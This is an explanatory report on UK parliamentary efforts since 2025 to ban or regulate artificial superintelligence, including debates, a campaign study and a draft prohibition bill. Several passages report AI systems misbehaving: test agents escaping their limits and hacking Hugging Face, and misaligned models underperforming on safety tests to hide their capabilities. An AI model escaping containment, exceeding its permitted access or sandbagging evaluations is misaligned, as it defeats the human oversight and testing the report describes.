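# The UK Parliament and the international regulation of superintelligence

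## What superintelligence is and how Britain makes law about AI

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that would surpass human abilities across most or all fields. No such system exists. Since late 2025, members of both Houses of the UK Parliament have pressed the government to prohibit its development and to seek an international agreement against it. By September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill for a ban, and the government had answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He wants the group to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its November 2027 summit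 (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

### The main terms

Definitions of superintelligence vary. The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for peers, described it in a paper for a January 2026 debate as a hypothetical AI that could outcompete humans in all cognitive tasks. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a LabourList article by a Labour supporter of a ban, set a lower bar of most cognitive and economically valuable tasks. The difference matters when drafting a law, because a system that beats people at most paid work might still fail at a few things children find easy, and so meet only the lower bar. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Politicians tend to conflate the two.

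Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested these models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Developers train such a model by running it on vast quantities of text and other data and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Compute is the computing capacity used to train the model and later to run it. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. The largest runs take well over 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). Compute on this scale comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and outsiders can count chips more easily than they can measure how clever a model is.

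AI companies now use their own systems to write code, repair research software and carry out experiments for the next generation of models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 describes a feedback loop that could follow, in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. In the most extreme form of this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Governments worry mainly about the speed, because each generation of AI would do more to shape the next, and new capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can measure them or design safeguards.

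All of this stems from the fear that people could lose control of AI. The House of Lords Library describes two ways this could happen. People might stop supervising AI properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque to check, because they trust machines too readily, or because competition pushes them to automate more than they can oversee. Alternatively, an AI system might itself undermine supervision, either because someone designed it to or because it is misaligned, meaning its behaviour conflicts with human intentions or values. A misaligned system could, for instance, hide what it can do by underperforming on safety tests. Some experts argue that such a system could threaten human survival if it gained control over weapons or financial systems. In October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, included AI that evades human control among potential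 future risks, though he added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

### Whether it will come, and when

Ministers do not claim to know whether or when superintelligence will arrive. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence and held that the government must take the possibility seriously. Two months later, the Labour peer Baroness Berger asked in the Lords when the government expected it. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence would emerge in the next couple of years, although he had only reported what some experts thought possible by 2030. The Conservative Lord Ranger of Northwood then told the House that most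 experts expect AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all".

Neither Leong nor Ranger named a survey or a forecaster, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. They may not have been dating the same event, since Leong spoke of AI exceeding human capabilities, while Ranger spoke of AGI and equated it with "the singularity", a word for runaway technological change. Their exchange is good evidence that politicians disagree, but it does little to establish the date. In the same session, the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko cited a firmer source, the second International AI Safety Report, published that day with guidance from 100 experts. He said its key finding was that general-purpose AI was improving faster than anticipated. That finding concerns the pace of progress so far and does not establish where progress will end.

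Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Volume of code is a loose measure of research progress. Anthropic also cautioned that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and "is not inevitable", though it might come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

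AISI cited further company figures in a letter to Burnham dated 29 November 2026, which the business magazine Inc. Russia summarised. In August 2026 Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Each day, the average researcher at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was directing AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) through nearly six eight-hour days of work, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had recorded no case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

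The curves are steep, but they come largely from the companies' internal estimates, as AISI acknowledged. It also said progress might slow because of shortages of computing capacity and new training data, and because current models cannot interpret ambiguous results by themselves. The last reason bears most directly on whether present methods can lead to superintelligence, because a system that cannot make sense of an unexpected result still needs a human scientist. The institute's overall judgment, which Burnham read to MPs, was that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. It added the words "though remain highly uncertain", as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

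Experts also disagree about how much harm would follow. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to a September 2026 review on the legal-news site Mondaq. The House of Lords Library cites a 2023 *Economist* article in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, and others called fears of an existential risk overdone. At the turn of 2026, the Library wrote that experts agreed existing systems were not capable of undermining human control, but differed on when, if ever, an AI system that actively resists control would become a significant risk.

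### Who makes the law

Parliament has two chambers, the elected House of Commons and the House of Lords, most of whose members are appointed for life. Ministers sit in either chamber and normally have a Commons majority. They propose most of the bills that become law, and government business takes precedence at most Commons sittings. Parliament debates those bills, can amend them, passes or rejects them, and holds ministers to account. In each House, a bill has a formal first reading, a debate on its principle at second reading, detailed scrutiny in committee, and two further stages before it goes to the other House. At the start of each session, the King reads out a speech that sets out the legislative programme. The government writes the speech, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

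Members outside the government have several ways to press it. They can ask oral or written questions, and the answers, such as those from Narayan and Leong, put government policy on the record. They can also secure a short debate, in which members speak on a chosen subject and a minister replies. The Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron secured one for 8 January 2026 on keeping advanced AI "safe and controllable". Select committees, which are small cross-party groups, take evidence, question ministers and publish reports to which the government normally responds. The chairs of the Commons committees form the Liaison Committee, which questions the Prime Minister. Burnham spoke there on 30 November.

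Members can also try to change the law themselves. Any member who is not a minister may bring a private member's bill, but in the Commons these bills compete for time on a few Fridays and seldom pass without government support. Mondaq's review describes them as a way to raise awareness and put pressure on ministers more than a realistic path to legislation. The Ten Minute Rule allows an MP to speak for up to ten minutes in favour of introducing such a bill, at a busy hour of the parliamentary day, before the House decides whether to allow it. Members may instead propose an amendment to a government bill, which is easier to find time for because ministers already want the bill to pass. The amendment must fall within the bill's subject, however, and the government can usually vote it down in the Commons. Peers and MPs can still cause real delay with amendments, as they did when a dispute over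 AI and copyright sent the Data (Use and Access) Bill back and forth between the two Houses.

### From the 2023 white paper to December 2026

Britain has no statute specifically on AI. In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It left regulation to existing regulators, who were to apply a common set of non-statutory principles in their own fields. The principles covered uses of AI rather than the technology itself. This approach works tolerably well for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, because a financial regulator already exists, but much less well for a frontier model, whose dangers may arise in the developer's laboratory before anyone uses it for a particular purpose.

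The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked that August for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill". The bill would require existing regulators to have due regard to the principles and would update their powers. The government left it out of the King's Speech in November 2023, a week after hosting the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Greg Clark, then the committee's chair, called the omission disappointing in the committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions*. He warned that by 2025 it might be too late for Britain's approach to become the international standard.

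Labour went further in its manifesto for the 2024 general election, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning, it repeated the commitment in the King's Speech that July. Unlike anything in the white paper, this regulation would bind the developers themselves.

The House of Lords Library traces how the government then delayed keeping this promise. In March 2025 a minister told MPs that the government was still refining its proposals and would consult the public "in due course". In June the *Guardian* reported that ministers had dropped a short AI bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session. In December the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, told the committee that she was considering "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than an all-encompassing bill. In LabourList, the supporter of a ban attributed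 the delay to "competing priorities".

The next session opened on 13 May 2026 with a King's Speech that did not mention AI. The Prime Minister's Office's briefing notes, *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), list 37 bills, including three drafts, but no AI bill. AI appears under the Regulating for Growth Bill as one of the technologies that would benefit from "sandboxes", trials in which the authorities temporarily relax existing rules under strict controls. The notes say that this is not deregulation, but it is also not the regulation of frontier developers that Labour had promised. The IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* observed that the government had spread digital policy across many bills. The speech presented the G20 presidency only as a means to growth and stability.

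Events that summer changed the politics of AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the limits of the test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents with their models. Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July, later called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had gained prominence since he took office.

On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face incident. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A month later, the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants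 to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham promised on 30 November to pass only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. He did not announce an AI bill. The cyber security bill toughens security rules for essential services, extends them to data centres and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As Downing Street describes it, the bill is about withstanding attacks and does not cover how companies develop frontier models.

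Labour had still not kept its 2024 promise at the start of December 2026. According to Mondaq's review, the next King's Speech is not expected before late 2027. Ministers can introduce an unannounced bill sooner, since the speech always allows for "other measures". If they wait for the next speech, binding rules could hardly take effect before 2028, about two years ahead of the earliest date Leong reported to the Lords.

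## What MPs and peers have asked for since 2025

Members of both Houses had no AI bill to amend, so they first used debates and questions to press ministers about AI. They did this at least five times between December 2025 and early February 2026. Their demands ranged from testing rules for the most powerful models to a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and ministers gave much the same answer to all of them.

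### The first calls for a prohibition

On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened a 90-minute debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs hold debates without votes. He spoke at length about human extinction but made fairly conventional requests for a cross-party AI bill and perhaps a select committee on AI. Most of the other speakers used their three minutes to discuss harms that already exist, such as deepfake pornography, chatbots that give children dangerous advice, and the unpaid use of novelists' work to train models.

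Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, was the only MP to call for a prohibition of superintelligence, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes Hansard. He wanted research and development to stop until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and under some degree of human and democratic control. He said the prohibition would be effective only if it were global and included the United States and China. He asked the government to bring the AI powers together as it had at Bletchley Park in 2023, because he thought later summits had put economic growth ahead of safety.

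Ben Spencer, who spoke for the Conservatives, called it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI. He argued that AI had become indispensable to defence, so Britain had to develop its own capabilities quickly. Both Lake and Spencer thought an agreement without the rival powers would be worth little, but they disagreed about whether those powers could be brought in and trusted to comply. Neither offered much evidence on that in the time he had.

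Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, raised a different objection, that regulating a technology was like trying to regulate the wheel instead of the car. Narayan, replying for the government, agreed and said that the vast majority of AI should be regulated where people use it. He told Lake that Britain was working with allies to raise security standards and shape norms for frontier AI, but he did not mention a prohibition. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked for a timetable for an AI bill and asked whether the bill would make developers evaluate frontier models before release. Narayan answered that the government did not speculate on legislation.

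Four weeks later, Lord Fairfax opened his debate on the warning from the head of MI5. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in the UK, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He feared there might be only about five years left to act. He thanked ControlAI, a campaign group that works to prevent superintelligence, for helping him prepare his speech.

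The other peers disagreed with one another, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a Conservative, backed a prohibition until people know how to control such a system, and he was the only speaker to consider how a government might enforce one. The most advanced models depend on chips that only a small number of machines can make, and companies install those chips in huge data centres, some in Britain. He asked who should have access to the chips and whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms. Baroness Kidron, who belongs to no party, was at least as worried about dependence as about loss of control. She said that well before any AI ran out of control, Britain could come to rely on foreign systems that it could neither inspect nor leave. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party cited experts who doubt that large language models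 will ever reach human-level intelligence. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister who spoke for the Conservatives, wanted an internationally accepted definition of AGI because he thought regulation would always lag behind without one.

Lord Leong did not respond directly to any of Fairfax's three requests. He said the government was preparing for the possibility of rapid progress in AI, but that safety was "not about stopping progress". The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether regulating AI only at the point of use gave a "free pass" to the developers of general-purpose models. Leong answered that AI had several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which of them to regulate. He personally thought a single bill covering everything would be very difficult to write and might miss something. He may well be right,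 but that is a weak reason to delay the narrower law Labour had promised, which would apply only to a handful of developers.

### The moratorium debate

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer whom ControlAI also supported, asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI. A moratorium, unlike a permanent ban, lasts only until stated conditions are met. Hunt wanted development to proceed only if it was safe and controllable. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), ten peers spoke before the minister did. Five supported a moratorium or a conditional prohibition, and the rest had various doubts.

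Hunt began with the race between companies, which he said had made superintelligence their explicit goal and felt compelled to move faster because their competitors were doing the same. A company that slows down alone falls behind, so only an agreement that covers all of them can relieve the pressure. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at the World Economic Forum in Davos the previous week that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Hunt wanted the government to take Hassabis at his word.

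He applied similar reasoning to states. Military powers want AI because it might give them a decisive advantage, but he could not see how the United States, China or Britain would gain by losing control of its own infrastructure or weapons. He argued that treaties are possible even in hostile times, since governments had agreed to reduce nuclear arms during the Cold War and more than 98% of the world's nations had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on substances that damage the ozone layer. These examples show that rivals can sometimes agree to give up something dangerous. They are less helpful for deciding what a treaty on superintelligence should say, because governments could already identify a warhead, a nerve agent or a refrigerant gas when they negotiated, and nobody has yet seen a superintelligence.

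Hunt's other model was the British committee under Mary Warnock that examined the ethics of human fertilisation and embryo research between 1982 and 1984. It proposed that researchers should not experiment on embryos beyond 14 days, when they could keep one alive for only about two days. The rule has lasted 40 years. Hunt argued that Warnock had dealt with the moral question before the technology arrived, and that the resulting framework had given British research a competitive advantage. The Conservative peer Baroness Harding of Winscombe had recommended the same approach in Fairfax's debate and raised it again at question time on 26 January. She argued that AISI studies what AI models do, and that ethicists, philosophers and social scientists should settle what the models ought to do. Clement-Jones noted that a Lords committee on AI had recommended this approach eight years earlier, to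 no effect.

The comparison makes a better case for an inquiry than for a moratorium. A laboratory can count days, and researchers in 1984 lost little by accepting a limit far beyond what any of them could do. There is no equally clear line between a very capable model and a superintelligent one, and the companies that would have to stop are already spending heavily to build superintelligence. Lord Tarassenko reached roughly the same conclusion. He supported Harding's idea of a commission, to be run with the help of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. But after talking to colleagues at the institute and at AISI, he had come to believe a moratorium would be unenforceable.

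Tarassenko also suggested defining the target of regulation with a scale from Google DeepMind's researchers, which sorts AI into five levels by comparison with human abilities. A system at the fifth level outperforms everyone. The scale rates narrow systems, built for one task, separately from general ones. By this measure AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is already superhuman within its field, while general AI was still at the first level. A law that banned "superhuman AI" without distinguishing narrow from general systems would therefore ban AlphaFold, which biologists use every day. Tarassenko thought the next level of general AI deserved more urgent attention. He asked for a consultation on regulating it and on whether to require companies to let AISI test their models.

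Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, agreed with Hunt about the danger. She called a moratorium "highly desirable" but did not think it possible in the short term. She said that while President Trump was in office, the United States would not regulate AI development and would probably obstruct others who tried. She wanted Britain to start alone by requiring researchers to report their progress to the government, and companies to report how they used AI and submit to audits. Since Trump's term lasts until January 2029, her objection also applies to anything Britain attempts during its G20 presidency.

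Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, doubted that any halt could be policed. He argued that North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though they require vast facilities that other countries can observe, and he thought superintelligence would take far fewer resources and be much easier to hide. He also thought whoever built it first would probably win everything, so he feared a "one-sided moratorium" that restrained the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on. Hunt had not proposed a one-sided moratorium, so this objection applies more to Fairfax's request for a ban on British soil. Markham's point about concealment is more serious, because cheating would also undermine an agreement that everyone had signed. How easily superintelligence could be hidden depends on how much computing power it would need. Goldsmith's account of scarce chips and enormous data centres suggests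 that it would be hard to hide, at least if models are built as they are today.

Lord Patel, a crossbencher, also thought moratoriums would not work and preferred domestic regulation in cooperation with countries such as South Korea and Australia. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a peer from the governing Labour Party, asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress the development of superintelligence. The Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger, however, called a moratorium and binding international regulation "our only hope". The Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium to last until machines could be given something like human virtue and be shut down safely. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee asked ministers to treat extinction as a national security priority and suggested starting talks in the Commonwealth.

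Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, did not use the word "moratorium", so she neither answered Hunt's question nor reassured Stevenson. She said that advanced AI had to remain "secure and controllable", and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most of it. AISI tracks whether AI is acquiring the abilities it would need to evade human control, and it coordinates a network of ten countries that work on how to test advanced models. She said ministers were ready to take further action, but she could not speculate on legislation. She ended by saying that being competitive in AI was the source of Britain's resilience and would keep the country "safest of all". Hunt had argued nearly the opposite, that competition is the main source of the danger.

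Five days later, Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive and when the government would regulate it. She wanted independent tests before and after companies release a model, because leading companies had broken their own safety pledges. According to Hansard, Leong told her, "We will legislate where necessary," so long as the law did not stifle innovation. Tarassenko asked again for a commission of experts, and Leong referred him to AISI's existing testing. In May, Narayan gave the Commons a similar list of measures, which included AISI, a stronger industry of firms that check AI products, and regulation at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026).

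### ControlAI's statement and what a signature means

Many of the members who spoke in these debates had already signed a statement that ControlAI circulates among politicians. The statement, published in full on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page, has three paragraphs. The first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The second welcomes specialised AI for science and medicine, and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

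A signatory thus affirms that experts have warned of extinction, without necessarily agreeing with them. The sentence on security is much blunter. The only action requested is the one in Labour's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy. The statement does not mention a ban, a moratorium or a treaty, and signing it does not commit anyone to vote for a particular bill. Its supporters want different things. Lake asked for a global prohibition, Dodds asked for compulsory evaluations, and Camrose wanted an agreed definition. The Labour supporter who wrote for LabourList proposed AISI as the regulator and wanted a law narrow enough to exclude specialised AI.

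City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that more than 100 politicians had signed by December 2025. The number had reached 125 by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so they could not vote on a Westminster bill.

These later figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a study by lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good as efficiently as they can. The study compares the campaign with eight others in Britain by how many people each recruited, how quickly, with how many staff, and with what starting advantages. ControlAI began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. About three employees approached members without an introduction and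 briefed them, usually one at a time, in more than 160 meetings. Roughly half of those who were not yet supporters when they met ControlAI later signed.

The table gives the study's figures for ControlAI and the three most comparable campaigns. The last two columns are ratios, and figures in brackets count only Westminster members.

| Campaign | What supporters did | Number | Period | Parliamentary staff | Recruits per year | Per staff member per year |
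|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement | 125 (93) | 16 months | About 3 | 94 (70) | 31 (23) |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | Signed a pledge | 87 | About 12 months | 3 to 5 | 87 | 17 to 29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | Backed a bill | 246 | About 5.5 years | 1 to 2 | 45 | 22 to 45 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | Signed a Commons motion | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 | 118 | 6 to 12 |

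The study concludes that ControlAI was among the fastest campaigns in the group and among the most efficient in its use of staff. The claim about speed holds up reasonably well, although the three other campaigns counted only Westminster politicians. Without its devolved members, ControlAI recruited about 70 people a year, fewer than the People's Pledge but still well ahead of Zero Hour. The claim about staff is weaker, because Zero Hour may have done just as well per employee, depending on whether it had one or two. The study also puts ControlAI's reach at 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but that is correct only if the 125 people it recruited are divided by roughly the membership of the two Westminster Houses. The 93 who sit in those Houses make up between 6% and 7% of the members.

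Wider reasons for caution include the writers' ties to ControlAI. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose this. They also argue that donors should give ControlAI more money, and they took their figures on its campaign largely from ControlAI. They compared it with well-known and fairly successful campaigns, which makes the test harder for ControlAI, but two of the eight recruited voters or local councillors instead of parliamentarians. They concede that some members might have reached the same view without a briefing, and that signatures are not policy. The Big Ask best illustrates the difference between signatures and policy, since it ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008.

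lgonza and the co-author also counted whom ministers meet. Between late 2024 and late 2025, government records show at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry about AI, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. As the study acknowledges, ministers meet companies as part of their job, and ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers. But backbenchers do not decide what goes into the King's Speech.

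### From regulation to a ban

Members' demands became more specific after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Berger told Fortune (2026) that global regulation would be difficult but "must urgently be the goal". Two Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and on 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, raised the subject at Prime Minister's Questions. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help reduce them. He invited members of all parties to join the discussion, as reported in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

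The same article describes a letter from Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD. Jones asked for a new multinational treaty for the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence". He said he did not want to ban innovation or scientific work, so his treaty would let companies go on building superintelligence under rules, whereas Lake, Fairfax and Foster wanted them to stop. The Cabinet Office replied that no country could tackle the risks alone, but did not take up the idea of a treaty.

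Two days later, on 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham to ask for a ban. They asked him to support the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced that week, which ControlAI had drafted, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). They also asked him to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing". The phrase suggests they wanted Britain to begin with whichever countries were ready, without waiting for the US and China.

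The signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, citing the Guardian). The Labour left-winger John McDonnell signed alongside Goldsmith and Foster. All three, like Butler, had also signed ControlAI's earlier statement. The letter has fewer signatories than the 93 at Westminster who had endorsed binding regulation by May, but its demands went considerably further. Signing it publicly commits a member to a position on a particular bill, but does not oblige them to attend on a Friday and vote for it.

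On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, published a report with different demands. It called for a risk-based AI law, in which obligations grow with the danger, and a single regulator for the whole supply chain, from the companies that develop models to the organisations that use them. *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) records the evidence the committee had taken from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the business professor Ethan Mollick. The committee later questioned Google, Microsoft, Meta and finally Narayan.

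The letter's signatories wanted to forbid one kind of system that does not yet exist, while the committee wanted to govern AI in general, including systems that already affect people's rights. The committee's regulator would have authority over developers straight away, without first having to define superintelligence, which would answer Clement-Jones's complaint about a free pass. But the committee's law would be the kind of all-embracing bill that Leong thought too difficult, and it would take longer to write than a ban on a single aim. Parliament could pass both the ban and the broader law. Lord Alton, who chaired the session with Yampolskiy and Mollick, and Sir Desmond Swayne, who attended it, had both signed ControlAI's statement.

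### What ministers have conceded

None of this has produced a commitment to legislate. In December 2025, Onwurah told the Westminster Hall debate that the Technology Secretary had promised legislation where it was needed. Leong's answer to Berger in February was almost identical, and no AI bill had followed by the end of November. Ministers avoided the subject of a ban in January, then rejected Sobel's bill in September.

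Their language about the danger has changed much more. In January, Lloyd spoke of "novel risks" and moved on to investment. On 30 November, Burnham warned the Liaison Committee of a "tipping point", the Associated Press reported. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He said he was relieved to have given the AI minister a seat in Cabinet, which he had needed persuading to do.

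Measured against Fairfax's three requests, this is limited progress. Burnham warned of "significant harm" but not of extinction. He has refused to support a bill that would prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain. He now wants an international agreement to keep AI under human control, but without a prohibition. The letter of 11 September asked him to use the G20 to seek an agreement, and eleven weeks later he said he would. Its signatories can claim some influence, but the public evidence does not support a much stronger claim. Burnham based his case on AISI's advice and on progress towards self-improving AI in recent months, and the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the government before the letter arrived.

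## The bill to prohibit superintelligence, clause by clause

Alex Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule on 8 September 2026. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists the motion as "Artificial superintelligence". Sobel told MPs that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Sobel, who supports a ban, had written for LabourList the previous December.

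He explained his reasoning further in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in The House. He argued that a superintelligent system would act for itself rather than serve as a weapon that a country could own and use, and that it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. If he is right, Britain would lose nothing by giving up superintelligence first, but would still be exposed to a system built elsewhere. This is why the bill combines a domestic ban with a duty to seek a treaty.

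ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the bill as a first step towards an international agreement. Parallel Parliament explains that an MP needs only a title and a one-sentence summary to introduce a bill of this kind, and that the full text may not follow. The detail is in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a 42-clause draft from May 2026. Out-Law's quotation of the main definition in September has "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities", so Sobel's version may also differ elsewhere.

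### A definition based on what a system could do

Clause 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. That covers almost anything built with machine learning, including a spam filter. Clause 3 defines the systems the bill would ban. An AI system is a superintelligence if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can disable, supplant, evade or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police, or stop them from doing their jobs.

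This definition depends on what a system could do to the state and does not mention intelligence, compute or comparison with human beings. The American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled two weeks later would also ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

ControlAI's approach has advantages. It does not require agreement on how to measure intelligence, and developers cannot escape the law by finding a training method that uses less compute. The definition also excludes narrow systems such as AlphaFold, because predicting a protein's shape does not help anyone outwit the police.

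It is harder to say whether a court could apply the definition before the damage happens. The words "can cause" refer to an ability, so prosecutors would not have to wait for an attack. Courts already judge such abilities. For example, a jury can find that a device was a bomb even though it never exploded, because experts have examined many bombs and can explain how this one would have worked.

There are no earlier examples of superintelligence to learn from. No laboratory could safely let a system try to defeat the army, and a misaligned system might hide its abilities during tests. The evidence would therefore consist of partial tests, probably in simulated networks, and experts' opinions about what the results implied. The defence would easily find other experts to dispute those opinions in court. A jury must be sure before it convicts, and this evidence seems unlikely to make it sure,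 except in a case so extreme that the trial would come too late.

The definition also sets no clear lower limit. In late November 2026, an attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and The Straits Times reported Burnham as saying there was evidence that AI had assisted it. Such an attack makes part of the government temporarily ineffective, and a minister could reasonably call the damage serious. Yet an AI tool that helps criminals take down a benefits system falls far short of superintelligence. The prosecution would have to show that the damage came from the AI's own capabilities rather than those of its users, and clause 3 contains no test for distinguishing the two.

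Sobel had used a tighter definition in an earlier amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. A system would have to meet all three conditions, and the word "autonomously" would exclude a tool that only works under a criminal's direction. Adding "autonomously" would improve Clause 3, because people are entitled to know in advance what the criminal law forbids, especially when the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

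### The three kinds of precursor

Because superintelligence is so hard to identify in time, most of the bill deals with what comes before it. ControlAI calls these precursors and divides them into resources, skills and accelerants. The Home Secretary would specify each in regulations and could add more later.

| Precursor | What the draft names | What the law would do | Maximum penalty for breaking the rule |
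|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Compute | Make providers record and report who uses it | A civil penalty with no stated limit |
| Skill | Cyberattack, manipulation of people, acquisition of money, development of high-risk technology | Make developers take precautions against improving it | A fine that the Home Secretary would set |
| Accelerant | Automated AI research and development | Ban work on it | Life imprisonment, or for a company 10% of turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater |

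The draft defines a resource as a measurable, essential input. Clause 4 requires the Home Secretary to name compute as a resource, defined as computing capacity on chips designed or configured primarily to speed up AI. The draft sets no minimum in FLOP or number of chips. Instead, under clause 12, the Home Secretary could designate companies that provide compute in the United Kingdom, giving priority to those with a large share of the national supply, and would publish a register of them.

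Each designated provider would then keep its own register of who each customer was, how much compute the customer received and, as far as the provider knew, what the customer wanted it for. At regular intervals, the provider would report its total capacity and the share going to each large customer. Every provider, designated or not, would have to tell the Home Secretary if it knew or suspected that a customer was using its compute to break the law. Banks already have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering.

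The register is among the more practical parts of the bill because it relies on things that a data centre can count and on records that cloud companies largely keep already for billing. However, it would not limit how much compute anyone could buy, and it would record a false purpose if a customer gave one. It would be most useful for showing the government which few companies have enough capacity to train a frontier model.

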